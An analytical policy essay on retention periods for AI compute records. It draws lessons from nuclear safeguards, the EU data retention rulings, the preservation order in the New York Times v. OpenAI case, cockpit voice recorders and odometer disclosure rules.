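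North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. In its first declaration, that May, the country reported about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors then took samples from the laboratory where this had happened.

The samples contained evidence of when the plutonium was separated from used fuel, because one form of it, plutonium-241, decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the americium already present, so the amount that has built up since shows when it took place. The samples pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991, which contradicted the account of a single operation.

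The measurements showed that the declared history was false, but not how much plutonium North Korea had made. In February 1993, the IAEA asked to inspect two sites that it suspected of holding undeclared waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT.

The fuel still in the reactor might have helped, because each rod's condition depends on where it was in the reactor and for how long. In 1994, North Korea removed about 8,000 rods without letting inspectors select and set aside the ones they needed, and much of this evidence was lost. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video series from the American national laboratory PNNL, covers South Africa, North Korea and Iraq as the cases that led the IAEA to seek wider inspection powers.

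Inspectors could settle most questions from South Africa's records because the government cooperated and the records were extensive. In North Korea, inspectors had good measurements but little cooperation. Keeping records longer would not have fixed that, since a state that submits a false declaration can also withhold or falsify the records behind it.

### Physical traces in reactors and AI chips

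Reactors and enrichment plants leave evidence that can partly replace lost records. In reactors that use graphite to slow neutrons, the neutrons gradually change the isotopes of impurities in the graphite, such as boron and titanium. A laboratory can measure samples of the graphite to estimate how much plutonium the reactor could have made over its life. Depleted uranium from an enrichment plant can similarly be used to estimate the plant's past production, especially if the country had one small plant and its feed material is well known, as was nearly the case in South Africa.

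AI chips also wear out with use. Their transistors switch slightly more slowly after years of use, and repeated heating and cooling weakens the solder. An inspector might be able to tell a heavily used chip from one stored for three years. But wear also depends on temperature and voltage, so it can give only a rough estimate of the hours of use. A chip's working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so it leaves no lasting trace of what the chip computed.

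Suppose an inspector can estimate a chip's working hours over three years to within about 2,600 hours, or 10% of that period. If the estimates for all 10,000 chips in a cluster are off in the same direction, perhaps because the room was warmer than the operator admitted, the total error is 26 million chip-hours, enough for nine runs of 10²⁵ FLOP at peak speed. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, leaving a typical total error of about 260,000 chip-hours, or a tenth of a run. Errors from heat or voltage would probably affect many chips at once.

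Even a perfect count of hours wouldn't distinguish training from answering users' questions, whereas the dates from North Korea's samples were direct evidence about the disputed activity. Wear might show that a cluster hadn't been idle for years as claimed, but it can't replace a record of training runs. Electricity records are a better backup, as they were in South Africa. The electricity supplier holds its own copies, so a compute rule could require it to keep large data centres' meter readings for as long as the operator keeps its totals.

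### First declarations and routine checks

Once the IAEA has verified a plant's stock on a given date, it can check the next stocktake using only the records since then. If stocktakes are a year apart and a dispute takes up to six months to resolve, 18 months of records are enough, and keeping them for five years leaves a wide margin. A first declaration has no earlier verified stock to start from, so the records have to go back to the day the plant opened, almost 17 years in South Africa's case.

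How much past a compute regulator needs depends on the rule. Suppose a rule takes effect on 1 January 2029:

- If it limits only new training runs, the first declaration can be a list of chips and their counter readings on that day. Nobody needs the records from 2027.
- If it limits cumulative compute, an operator that pretrained a base model in 2027 and trains it further in 2029 has to prove the 2027 total.
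- If it bans possession of certain models, the operator has to account for every earlier run that could have produced one.

Under the second and third kinds of rule, operators could delete the evidence before the rule applied to them. Legislators could prevent this by requiring operators to keep existing records from the day the law passes, or earlier if existing powers allow it. The duty should last until the inspector has verified the first declaration. In South Africa, where the government cooperated, this took two years for the main plant.

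The inspector doesn't need the same detail about every old run. The operator could keep full records for models that it still uses or trains from, and only totals and hashes for the others. A model that the operator claims to have deleted is harder to deal with, because its training records can show what it was but not whether anyone still has a copy of the weights.

Nuclear inspectors can weigh the uranium that a plant claims to hold, even if its records are poor. Chip-hours leave no material to weigh, which is an argument for keeping compute records longer than the nuclear rule requires, particularly the records behind a first declaration. Every later total depends on that declaration, and South Africa's nuclear declaration needed correcting years after the IAEA accepted it. Keeping the original records for some years after the inspector verifies the opening total would leave time for similar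 corrections.

### Splitting custody of compute records

The nuclear system suggests this division for compute records:

| Compute record | Nuclear counterpart | Holder | Kept until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training transcripts, weight snapshots and telemetry | Operating records | Operator | The minimum period ends and the inspector has verified the totals |
| Job lists and hourly totals | Accounting records | Operator | The full retention period ends |
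| Daily hashes and monthly totals | State's reports | Inspector | The rule no longer applies |
| Register of chips and verified opening totals | IAEA's inventory | Inspector | The rule no longer applies |

The inspector's share is small enough to keep indefinitely. If each of 1,000 data centres sends one 32-byte hash a day, covering all its records through a hash tree, ten years of hashes take about 117 MB. The monthly totals add very little. A thief who stole the inspector's files would learn how busy each data centre had been but would not get any weights or training data. If an operator went bankrupt, the inspector would still have the totals.

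The inspector should send each operator the totals it holds, as the IAEA does with its own figures. It could do this twice a year and allow 30 days for objections. Otherwise, an operator could claim six years later that the inspector's total had always been wrong, when the records needed to check it were gone.

Under split custody, the operator can still destroy the originals, leaving the inspector with hashes and nothing to compare them to. The IAEA can put seals on containers and equipment if the state agrees, and an inspector could similarly seal a cabinet of disks at the operator's site. A seal would show that someone had opened the cabinet but wouldn't stop them from wiping the disks. A stronger option is for a third party to hold an encrypted copy that can be read only with keys from both the operator and the inspector. The operator would still have to trust that nobody could break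 the encryption during the retention period. Because of that risk, second copies make the most sense for important records that aren't very sensitive, such as job lists.

For very dangerous records, the inspector may prefer that nobody keeps a copy. The IAEA's team accepted copies of South Africa's production records, but recommended that South Africa keep the remaining archive on its weapons for three months, in case of further questions, and then destroy it. The training transcript of a model that can design weapons would need similar treatment, since anyone who obtained it could train the model again. Before the operator deletes the transcript, the inspector should sign a statement of what it checked and what it found, because nobody will be able to repeat the check.

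## Legal limits on keeping everything, after the EU data retention ruling

In April 2014, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, struck down the Data Retention Directive (2006/24/EC) for making companies keep too much data. The directive had required telecom companies to keep records of everyone's calls and internet connections in case the police needed them. The court's reasons also matter for compute records, some of which name customers or contain what users typed.

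### What the directive required

The EU adopted the Data Retention Directive in March 2006, after terrorist attacks in Madrid and London. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation report on the Data Retention Directive (Directive 2006/24/EC)* (2011), telecom companies were by then storing fewer records because flat-rate and prepaid plans had reduced the need for detailed billing data. This left fewer records for the police to request.

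The directive covered traffic and location data, which show who contacted whom, when, for how long, on what device and from where. Under Article 1, it applied to companies' data as well as individuals', but not to the content of calls or messages. Article 6 let each country choose a retention period between six months and two years from the date of the communication. By 2011, ten countries had chosen one year for all data, three had chosen six months, and Poland had chosen two years.

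When the retention period ended, companies had to destroy the data, except any that the authorities had accessed and preserved. Belgium, Estonia and Spain did not explicitly include this duty in their national laws.

### Why the Court annulled it

The ruling, known as *Digital Rights Ireland* after the campaign group that brought one of the cases, dates from 8 April 2014, according to FRA's *CJEU* (2014), a case record from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. The Court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim. But a law that limits the rights to privacy and data protection must also be proportionate, which means that it may go no further than its aim requires. The Court found several faults:

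- The directive covered everybody. The human rights judgment *Centrum för Rättvisa v. Sweden* summarises this objection: the directive made no "differentiation, limitation or exception" in light of its aim. Companies had to keep data even on people with no link to any crime.
- It set no real limits on access. Each country defined serious crime for itself, and the directive didn't require a court or independent body to approve requests. In 2011, eleven countries required a judge's approval every time, while two seem to have required only a written request.
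- It had no objective basis for the length. The English judgment *Davis & Ors v SSHD* quotes the Court's reasoning: the six-month minimum applied to every category of data, however useful, and the directive gave no criteria for choosing a period between six and 24 months.
- It protected the data poorly. Business Review reported the finding that safeguards against abuse and unlawful access were insufficient. The Court also objected that companies could consider cost when deciding how well to secure the data, and that the directive did not ensure irreversible destruction.

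The Court did not say that two years, or any other period, was too long. Germany's constitutional court, however, had described six months in 2010 as the longest retention period that could be proportionate.

### How old the data were when police asked for them

The Commission's 2011 evaluation contained figures that could have helped to justify a period. It gives the age of the data that authorities in nine countries obtained in 2008, measured at the time of the request:

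| Age of data | Fixed phones | Mobile phones | Internet | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 61% | 70% | 56% | 67% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28% | 18% | 19% | 19% |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 11% | 18% | 12% |
| Over 1 year | 3% | 1% | 7% | 2% |

Overall, 86% of the data were less than six months old, rounded up to around 90% in the evaluation's text. Britain made about two-thirds of the requests, so these figures are largely British.

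Figures on police requests may be an unreliable guide to whether six months of data is enough for most investigations, because police can't obtain data that companies have deleted and may not bother to ask for it. In Poland, where companies kept data for two years, 9.5% of requests in 2009 were for data more than a year old. In Ireland, where police could also get data up to two years old, the share was 3.7%. In Spain, where companies kept data for one year, it was zero.

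Polish requests also did not fall steadily with age. Authorities made 13,984 requests for data between 18 and 21 months old, and 34,628 for data between 21 and 24 months old. They may have hurried to request data before companies deleted it, though the evaluation gives no explanation. Polish police often had to send the same request to several mobile companies, so there were far fewer investigations than requests.

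Lithuania, which required only six months of retention, gives the best indication of how often a short period leaves requests unmet. In 2009, its authorities made 65,703 requests for data up to six months old, and companies met all but six. Companies met only 196 of the 6,770 requests for older data. The evaluation doesn't say why the others failed, but deletion is the obvious explanation. About 9% of all Lithuanian requests therefore seem to have come too late, not counting any that police never made because they knew the data were gone.

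A later study, done for the Commission in 2020, also suggested that police requests depend on the law. It indicated that police mostly requested data up to a year old in countries with mandatory retention, and data three to six months old in countries without it (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026, *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, a briefing for the European Parliament).

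These figures count requests and don't measure how much the data helped. Governments told the Commission that older data could be crucial in cases of terrorism, organised crime and complex financial crime, which often take months to detect. Like financial crime, compute violations will probably often take months to detect.

Good evidence on whether retention reduces crime is also scarce. Mildebrath and González Vidal describe a 2026 study of 11 EU countries that found lower crime rates at least a year after a retention law began. The effect seemed to come from deterrence rather than more arrests, in which case counting requests misses part of the benefit. Courts have not insisted on statistics, however. In a 2024 case against Slovenia, the European Court of Human Rights had "no doubt" that telecom data could be of considerable importance to the police, although nobody had shown this with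 empirical data.

A compute regulator could collect better evidence from the start by noting how old each record it requests is, whether the operator still had it, and whether it helped. The directive required statistics on the first two, but only nine countries supplied them in full for 2008 or 2009.

### What later rulings allow

The directive was invalid from the day it came into force, as SCL's *Data Retention Directive Declared Invalid* (2014) reported. National retention laws did not automatically end with it, so the Court later judged several of them under an older EU directive on privacy in electronic communications.

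In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court ruled that countries may not require general retention of everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime, even serious crime. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed some retention under conditions that the legal journal eucrim summarises. To fight serious crime, a country may require targeted retention, limited by objective criteria such as the people or places concerned. To protect national security, it may order general retention for a limited time if the threat is genuine and present or foreseeable, and if a court or independent body can review the order. The country may extend the order if the threat continues.

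The national security exception can become permanent in practice. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that the French authorities have continuously affirmed a national security threat since 1994. Two of France's highest courts have accepted this approach, although lawyers disagree about whether it complies with EU law. A government could try to justify an order to retain broad AI records in the same way, but it would have to keep renewing the order and defending it in court.

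A short retention period doesn't make general retention lawful. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the Court rejected a German law that required only four weeks of retention for location data and ten weeks for most other traffic data. Even a few weeks of such data can reveal where people live, whom they see and how they spend their days.

The Court has been more flexible about IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. In a second *La Quadrature du Net* ruling, in 2024, it allowed general retention of these addresses to identify people who infringe copyright online, provided that a "watertight" separation from other data prevents anyone from drawing conclusions about users' private lives.

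Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, wants to extend that approach to all traffic and location data. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) describes his opinion of 3 September 2026 on a Belgian law that doesn't require such separation. He considers several of the law's rules unlawful, partly because they let companies decide in some circumstances which data to keep and whether to extend the retention period. The opinion isn't binding, and the Court hasn't ruled yet.

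Szpunar also argues that a national court can't keep an unlawful retention rule in force temporarily while legislators replace it. If a compute rule covered every kind of record in one clause, a single judgment could therefore end the requirement to keep any of them. A court could more easily strike down only the requirement to keep user data if chip totals were covered in a separate clause.

The Commission has been working on a new EU data retention law. It planned to finish assessing the options in early 2026 and possibly propose a law by mid-year. By July, the prospects looked less certain because at least one influential country had reservations. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have made a proposal.

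Most EU governments want a retention period of about one year and no less than six months. According to *Uchovávání dat o síťovém provozu v EU opět na scéně*, on the Czech news site Root.cz, a Council paper also suggested including hosting and cloud storage. A company that rents out AI chips might then have to keep customers' IP addresses under the telecom law as well as usage records under a compute rule.

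National retention periods still vary widely under the requirement to keep data only as long as "strictly necessary". Italy in effect keeps phone and internet traffic data for six years for organised crime and terrorism cases, while the German government has proposed three months for IP addresses.

### Which compute records the reasoning reaches

Hourly chip totals need not contain personal data, so the privacy objections hardly apply to them. Job logs, however, often record which engineer started each job, which can reveal that person's working hours. An operator can avoid this by replacing the name with a project number before putting the log into long-term storage.

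Cloud records also name customers. A compute rule can limit these records according to how much computing a customer uses, an objective criterion that the telecom directive lacked. A student who rents one H100 for a week uses 168 chip-hours, or 0.006% of the chip-hours that a 10²⁵ FLOP training run needs at peak speed, so the student's name doesn't help anyone find a large training run. A rule could require long-term identity records only above a much higher threshold, with use added up across linked accounts so that a customer can't stay below it by opening many small ones.

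User prompts are the hardest records to justify keeping because they are content, which the telecom directive excluded. The Court relied on that exclusion in 2014 when it found that the directive left the essence of the right to privacy intact. EU law doesn't allow a measure to damage that essence, however useful the measure is. A rule requiring operators to store every prompt could therefore fail before a court considered the retention period.

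The traffic-hashing design by Cankaya's group has this problem, because the operator keeps everything that users send and receive. The inspector normally sees only hashes, which reduces the intrusion, but the Court treats storage and access as separate interferences with privacy. To solve this, the inspector could choose a random sample each day and have the secure facility check it within a week. The operator could then delete the prompts and keep the hashes and the result. An inspector who became suspicious two years later couldn't repeat those checks, but could still use the chip totals and training records.

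EU law may treat the hashes differently depending on who holds them. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the national governments agreed on 21 October 2026 to seek a new article on pseudonymised data, which identify people only when combined with other information. The article reflects an approach under which the same data can be personal for one organisation but not for an independent recipient that has no realistic means of identifying anyone. A hash of a long prompt might therefore not be personal data for the inspector, but identification becomes realistic if the inspector can demand the original and read it. The inspector would have a stronger case that the hashes are not personal data if originals were checked only inside the secure facility.

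Szpunar's idea of separation conflicts with the need to link records. An inspector has to connect chips, jobs and customers to add up the compute used in a training run, and full separation would prevent this. For large corporate customers, linking these records reveals little about anyone's private life, so the operator could keep them linkable and store prompts in a separate system under different keys.

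### Companies and trade secrets

Companies have weaker privacy rights than people. The EU's general data protection law covers only living individuals, and the Court has held that a company can rely on the Charter's data protection rights only if its official name identifies a person. Companies can still challenge a disproportionate rule under other rights, such as the freedom to conduct a business.

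Trade secret law doesn't prevent a compute regulator from demanding records. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets allows laws that require companies to disclose secrets to authorities in the public interest. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires those authorities to request only the data they strictly need, protect it, and delete it once they no longer need it. An inspector who wants to keep monthly totals indefinitely would need a continuing reason, such as enforcing a limit on cumulative compute.

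Much of the operator's burden is having to keep secrets that a thief might steal. If the chance of a leak is 1% a year, it is about 2% over two years and nearly 10% over ten. This is another reason to keep training transcripts for less time than chip totals, even when neither contains personal data.

### Whether licensed industries are different

Many industries must keep routine records even when nobody is suspected of wrongdoing. Brokers must keep emails, lorries must carry tachographs, and banks must record transactions. EU banks will also have to give criminal investigators certain transaction records in a standard electronic format, according to Mondaq's *Following The Money*. One argument is that a company that chooses to run thousands of AI chips can accept similar duties as a condition of doing business.

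This is a good argument for keeping records about the operator itself, but a weaker one for keeping records about its customers. Telecom was a regulated industry too, and the Court annulled its retention rule because of what the records revealed about users. Retention rules can cover customers, as they do for banks, but EU law limits how long banks may keep those records, which causes the conflict with US sanctions rules described earlier. The Commission has also put off deciding whether to widen investigators' access to financial information, because it thinks it is too early to tell whether wider access would be necessary and proportionate.

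### A checklist for compute records

A retention rule for AI operators has a better chance of surviving a challenge in the EU if its drafters can answer these questions:

- **Why this long?** The rule should state which delays each period allows for and what evidence supports them. "Five years for all records" would repeat the telecom directive's mistake. A review every few years could shorten a period if inspectors never ask for the oldest records.
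- **Which types of data need separate treatment?** At a minimum, the rule should distinguish chip totals, training records, customer identities and user prompts. Operators shouldn't be able to add categories or extend periods on their own.
- **Who can see the records, and who approves it?** Inspectors can check chip totals routinely. To read prompts or look up an individual customer, they should first give a court or independent body their reasons. A log of every access would help to expose misuse.
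- **When must the operator delete them, and how can anyone check?** Customer and prompt data need a maximum period as well as a minimum. The operator must also delete backups, unless an authority has ordered it to preserve them.

Encryption makes deletion more reliable. If the operator encrypts each month's prompts with a different key, it can destroy that key when the prompts are due for deletion, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including backups. Destroying the key doesn't prove that nobody made an unencrypted copy earlier. If the operator also logs each key's destruction and sends the inspector a hash of the log, the inspector can later distinguish scheduled deletion from an attempt to destroy evidence.

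## Preserving records after a trigger or keeping them all

A maximum retention period for prompts and customer data needs an exception for records required by an inquiry. Some systems preserve records only under such an exception. The operator keeps everything in a short rolling buffer, which overwrites its oldest records until a trigger, such as a failed inspection, freezes it. The alternative is to keep every record for a fixed period, with or without a trigger. A short buffer leaves less private and secret material to steal, but it helps an inspector only if it is frozen before the relevant records are overwritten.

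### Freezes in existing law

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), also called the Budapest Convention, contains a widely used model for preserving records after a trigger. Under Article 16, authorities must be able to order someone to preserve specified computer data quickly, especially data that could easily be lost. An order lasts up to 90 days, and a country may allow renewals. The order gives authorities time to seek access to the data but doesn't let them read it. The power is for specific criminal investigations, so it doesn't cover keeping everybody's data in case a crime comes to light later.

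Article 29 lets one country ask another to freeze data, which would help if a suspected operator's data centre is abroad. The request must name the offence, the data and the connection between them. The freeze lasts at least 60 days and continues while the other country decides whether to hand over the data.

Countries must also be able to make the data holder keep an Article 16 order secret. Secrecy works well when a cloud company holds a suspicious customer's records, but when the operator itself is the suspect, the order alerts it to the investigation. The inspector should therefore already have hashes of the records, so that a last-minute deletion is obvious.

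Under section 2703(f) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, a provider of communications or remote computing services must preserve records for 90 days if a government body asks, and for another 90 if it asks again. USENIX's *§ 2703(f) Requests to Preserve*, a slide from 2001, explains that the request needs no court order but covers only existing records. If a company keeps records for 30 days before overwriting them, a request on 1 June would save most of May's records, but the company could still overwrite anything it recorded after the request. A company that trains only its own models may not count as such a provider, so a compute rule would need to include its own power to freeze records.

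The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, objects that investigators regularly have providers copy tens or hundreds of thousands of private accounts just in case, and often take much longer than 90 days to return with a warrant.

A company that expects a lawsuit must also preserve relevant evidence, even before a court orders it to. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) describes the standard under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure as "reasonable steps" in proportion to the needs of the case. The company is the first to decide which steps are reasonable, and its opponent might not challenge that decision until months of data have been lost.

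### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training AI models on its articles. It also claimed that people used ChatGPT to read its articles without paying, and chat logs might show whether they did. OpenAI kept most ChatGPT conversations, but when a user deleted one, OpenAI erased it within 30 days. It also erased logs from its API, the interface that other companies' software uses, after 30 days.

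On 13 May 2025, the magistrate judge in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on (Wang, 2025). The order had no end date and applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. In January, the judge had refused a similar request from the Times and other publishers, but had asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would do so without an order.

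The order came more than 16 months after the lawsuit began. Because OpenAI erased deleted chats after 30 days, the order could save only those deleted since about mid-April 2025. Roughly 15 months of deleted chats were already gone. The publishers accused OpenAI of destroying evidence. OpenAI replied that it had deleted nothing in response to the lawsuit, and that it had told the Times about its deletion policy in February 2024, ten months before the newspaper objected.

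OpenAI asked the district judge to cancel the order, mainly for these reasons:

- **Privacy.** Users had deleted chats about their finances, relationships and business secrets because OpenAI had promised to remove them.
- **Burden.** Full compliance would take months of engineering work.
- **Need.** OpenAI already had tens of billions of chats that the publishers could sample. It argued that they had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data they wanted saved had nothing to do with their claims.
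- **No evidence of selective deletion.** The publishers had not shown that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were more likely to delete their chats. API customers couldn't pick out individual logs for deletion anyway.

Judge Sidney Stein kept the order in place on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he found it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be infringing copyright.

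OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. The order did not affect API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stored their prompts or answers. A compute rule that relies on freezes must therefore also require operators to create the records and keep them for a minimum time.

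The two sides tried to settle the dispute by comparing samples of deleted and retained chats, but they still disagreed on 22 September (Whitford, 2025, *OpenAI, news outlets at loggerheads over ChatGPT sampling in US copyright case*). They then agreed to end OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats as of 26 September, after four and a half months. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) still required OpenAI to keep what it had already saved, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to continue saving chats from accounts linked to about 90 listed web domains.

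The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats in the same case. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* confirms that the company complied, after putting the chats through a process meant to remove personal details. The lawsuit was still running in autumn 2026.

The freeze limited to the listed domains covered much less than the original order. A compute inspector could narrow a freeze further by naming a training run, its chips and its dates, which would usually leave out customers' chats.

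### Overwritten cockpit recordings

Most aircraft carry a cockpit voice recorder that keeps only the last two hours of sound. A severe crash cuts the power, which stops the recorder. After a milder incident, someone has to switch it off before it records over the evidence.

In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in flight. The plane landed safely, but nobody pulled the cockpit voice recorder's circuit breaker, and the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the recording was completely overwritten. In 2017, an Air Canada plane nearly landed on a taxiway in San Francisco and flew over two waiting aircraft. Its recording was lost before the airline's officials understood how serious the incident had been.

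*25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), a rule from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes the Air Canada case and many others. Investigators listed 14 events with overwritten recordings between 2003 and 2018, and by January 2024 they had counted at least 14 more. Airliners built on or after 16 May 2025 must now keep 25 hours of sound, and most smaller new aircraft have until 2029. Congress has also required airlines to refit their existing planes by May 2030.

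Adding the longer memory to a new aircraft costs at most about $5,200, while a replacement recorder for an existing one costs about $25,000. Pilots' unions objected that employers or prosecutors could misuse a full day of conversation. The FAA decided that the safety benefit outweighed this risk. It is barred from using the recordings to penalise crews, but it has no control over what airlines do with them.

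Even a longer buffer will overwrite records unless someone stops it in time. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) called for both 25-hour recorders and better airline procedures for saving recordings. In that accident, investigators knew within hours that a panel had come off. A compute violation gives no such signal, so extending the buffer by a day, or even a month, would often make no difference.

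### How many cases a buffer loses

Suppose suspicion arises 24 months after a violation on average, with the exponential distribution used earlier for detection delays, and the freeze takes effect at once. The chance that a buffer of B months has already overwritten the records of the violation is

**e^(−B/24)**

| Length of buffer | Cases in which the records are gone |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 96% |
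| 6 months | 78% |
| 12 months | 61% |
| 24 months | 37% |
| 60 months | 8% |

An inspector usually needs more than one day's records. If the violation happens on the last day of a three-month run, a six-month buffer would still hold the whole run in only 12% of cases and part of it in another 10%.

The result depends heavily on the average delay. If violations took three months to discover on average, a six-month buffer would lose the records in only 14% of cases.

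A trigger that doesn't depend on suspicion can also save records. If suspicion takes 24 months to arise on average, such triggers would have to work in about nine out of ten cases for a six-month buffer to lose as few records as a 60-month one. The required rate may be even higher, because operators who avoid the triggers are probably also the ones who stay hidden longest.

### Five possible triggers

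| Trigger | Who learns of it first | How a dishonest operator could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Model release | The operator, before the public | Keep the model internal, or release it through another company |
| Compute threshold crossed | The operator, unless chips report directly to the inspector | Split the run, mislabel its jobs or use unregistered chips |
| Whistleblower report | Whoever receives the report | Let few people know, or discourage them from speaking |
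| Change of ownership | The buyer and seller | Transfer control through a lease or holding company |
| Failed inspection | The inspector | Deceive the inspector, or postpone the visit |

**Model release** is the hardest trigger for a commercial developer to avoid, because it usually trains models to sell them. But the buffer must cover both the training run and the time between the end of training and release. GPT-4 seems to have launched about six months after its training ended, so at launch a six-month buffer would have held little or none of the records from its 95-day run. Using the earlier values, a typical model needs a buffer of at least six months, and a cautious rule needs 15 months.

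**A compute threshold** can freeze records while training is still going on. The trigger should be well below the legal limit. In the earlier example of a hidden 14-month run that crosses the limit on its last day, a six-month buffer would have lost the first eight months of records by then. A trigger at a tenth of the limit would freeze the records after about six weeks if the run went at a steady speed. Many large experiments would also set off the trigger, and operators would have to store those records too. Until chips have tamper-resistant meters, the trigger also depends on operators reporting their own runs honestly.

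A whistleblower can reveal a run that no meter recorded, though perhaps years later. If employees report to the company's compliance office, the company learns first and may not tell the authorities, as in the Cadence case. An internal report should therefore start the freeze, and the company should have to tell the inspector within a few days.

**A change of ownership** provides little evidence about whether anyone broke a rule. It is useful as a trigger mainly because a new owner may replace the old computer systems and discard their logs. The freeze on deleting records should start before the sale closes, while the seller still controls them.

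**A failed inspection** is the only trigger on the list that the inspector always learns of first. The freeze should begin when the inspector announces the visit. Otherwise, an operator with a 30-day buffer could postpone the visit for a month while its system automatically deleted the records. Refusing to admit the inspector should count as a failed inspection.

Inspectors could also freeze records at random. If a hidden run appears in the logs as 30 jobs and inspectors freeze the records of 5% of all jobs, they have a 79% chance of preserving records from at least one of the 30. Random freezing works even if the operator keeps the model internal, but only on jobs that appear in the logs.

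### Long-kept totals with a shorter buffer of detail

Usage totals and hashes should be kept for a fixed period, because an inspector needs them to notice that a threshold was crossed. Telemetry is cheap enough to store for a fixed period too, but users' prompts should be held only in a short-term buffer.

It is harder to decide whether to keep all training transcripts and weight snapshots or preserve them only after a trigger. Daily checkpoints are cheap to store, so the main reason to delete them early is secrecy. But if an operator deletes its transcripts after 15 months because no trigger has occurred, and suspicion arises four years after the run, an inspector can still use the compute totals to check a FLOP limit but can no longer check whether the operator trained on a banned dataset. A rule about training data therefore needs a longer retention period for transcripts than a rule about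 compute alone.

If every release freezes a model's training records for three years, released models' records are kept as long as they would be under a fixed three-year period starting at release. Using triggers saves storage because the operator could delete detailed records early for the many experiments that never set one off. This also gives operators an incentive to log a final run as an experiment, which is a good reason to add random freezes.

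Fixed periods can lose evidence too. Boeing's procedure for removing parts had a history of compliance problems that began at least ten years before the Alaska Airlines accident. The recommendations that followed included keeping compliance enforcement and audit records older than five years, according to CBS News. A compute rule with a fixed period should therefore let an inspector order, before the period ends, that individual records be kept longer.

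A freeze during an investigation should expire unless the inspector renews it, as under the Budapest Convention. The operator needs spare storage to save new records while the old ones stay frozen. Operators could practise once a year by freezing one run's records and checking a week later that none have been overwritten. Otherwise, they might discover during an investigation that freezing records takes months of engineering.

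## Keeping records through a chip's service life and resale

Chip records need their own retention period, even when the records of a training run have been frozen, because the chips may stay in use for years, under other owners and in other countries. An inspector who wants to know where a chip has been and how much it has computed needs some records to last as long as the chip does.

### How long AI chips stay in use

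Epoch AI has measured how long chip designs remain in use for training frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest by training compute when published. It counted from a design's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. For the five designs from Nvidia's V100 onwards that appear to be no longer used for frontier training, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years. Epoch treats a design as no longer used for this purpose after seven months without a new frontier model, because longer gaps have been rare.

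Five designs are a small sample, and a chip can be newer than its design. A company that buys a chip two years after the design came out can expect a median of less than two years of frontier training from it. The chip can then do other work. When Epoch also counted smaller notable models, one recent design was still in use 6.5 years after its release.

Company accounts give a different figure, the number of years over which a company spreads the cost of its hardware. Large cloud firms use roughly five or six years, according to Fortune (2026). In January 2025, Amazon cut its estimate for some servers and networking equipment from six years to five because of the pace of AI development, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Meta lengthened its estimate for most of its servers that year, from four or five years to 5.5, which raised its 2025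 profit by $1.00 a share (Hudson Labs). These estimates of useful life don't show when anyone switched a machine off.

Brightman, a critic quoted by Fortune, thinks the real lives are much shorter. He counts hardware as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers running costs, yearly depreciation and the cost of capital. But an owner who has already bought a chip can sensibly keep using it as long as its revenue exceeds its running costs, or sell it at a lower price. Analysts writing for SiliconANGLE (2025) expect training chips to move on to inference (running finished models) and think five years is a more cautious estimate than six.

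None of these figures shows how often owners resell chips or how old chips are when they stop working. A rule shouldn't depend on a guess about either. It can instead require some records to be kept until the chip is destroyed.

### What a fixed five-year period loses

Suppose a company installs a chip in January 2026 and sells it in January 2030, and the buyer retires it in January 2033. If each record must be kept for five years from its creation, all the records still exist at the time of the sale. By the time the buyer retires the chip, the owners may have deleted everything from 2026 and 2027.

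A counter that never resets would fill only part of this gap. Suppose it shows 50,000 working hours at retirement and the surviving records cover 35,000 of them. The other 15,000 must date from 2026 and 2027, but nobody can tell which months they came from or whether they match what the company reported then. For 10,000 such chips, that is 150 million chip-hours, enough for more than 50 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP at peak speed.

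Keeping every log for ten years would close the gap but expose the seller's secrets for longer. Only the records of the chip's identity, owners and usage totals need to last as long as the chip.

### Odometer readings

US car buyers have had a right to a written mileage statement since the 1970s. Under the current rule, *Odometer Disclosure Requirements* (2019) from the road-safety regulator NHTSA, the seller writes the reading, the date, the car's identification number and both parties' names and addresses on the car's ownership title. The seller also certifies that the reading is the true mileage as far as they know, or states that the reading is unreliable or that the mileage exceeds what the odometer can show. The buyer signs the same statement.

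At first, some states allowed the odometer statement on a separate sheet, which a seller could easily alter or throw away. A 1986 law moved it to the car's title and barred states from licensing a car without it. A chip registry could similarly refuse to recognise a new owner until it has a signed reading.

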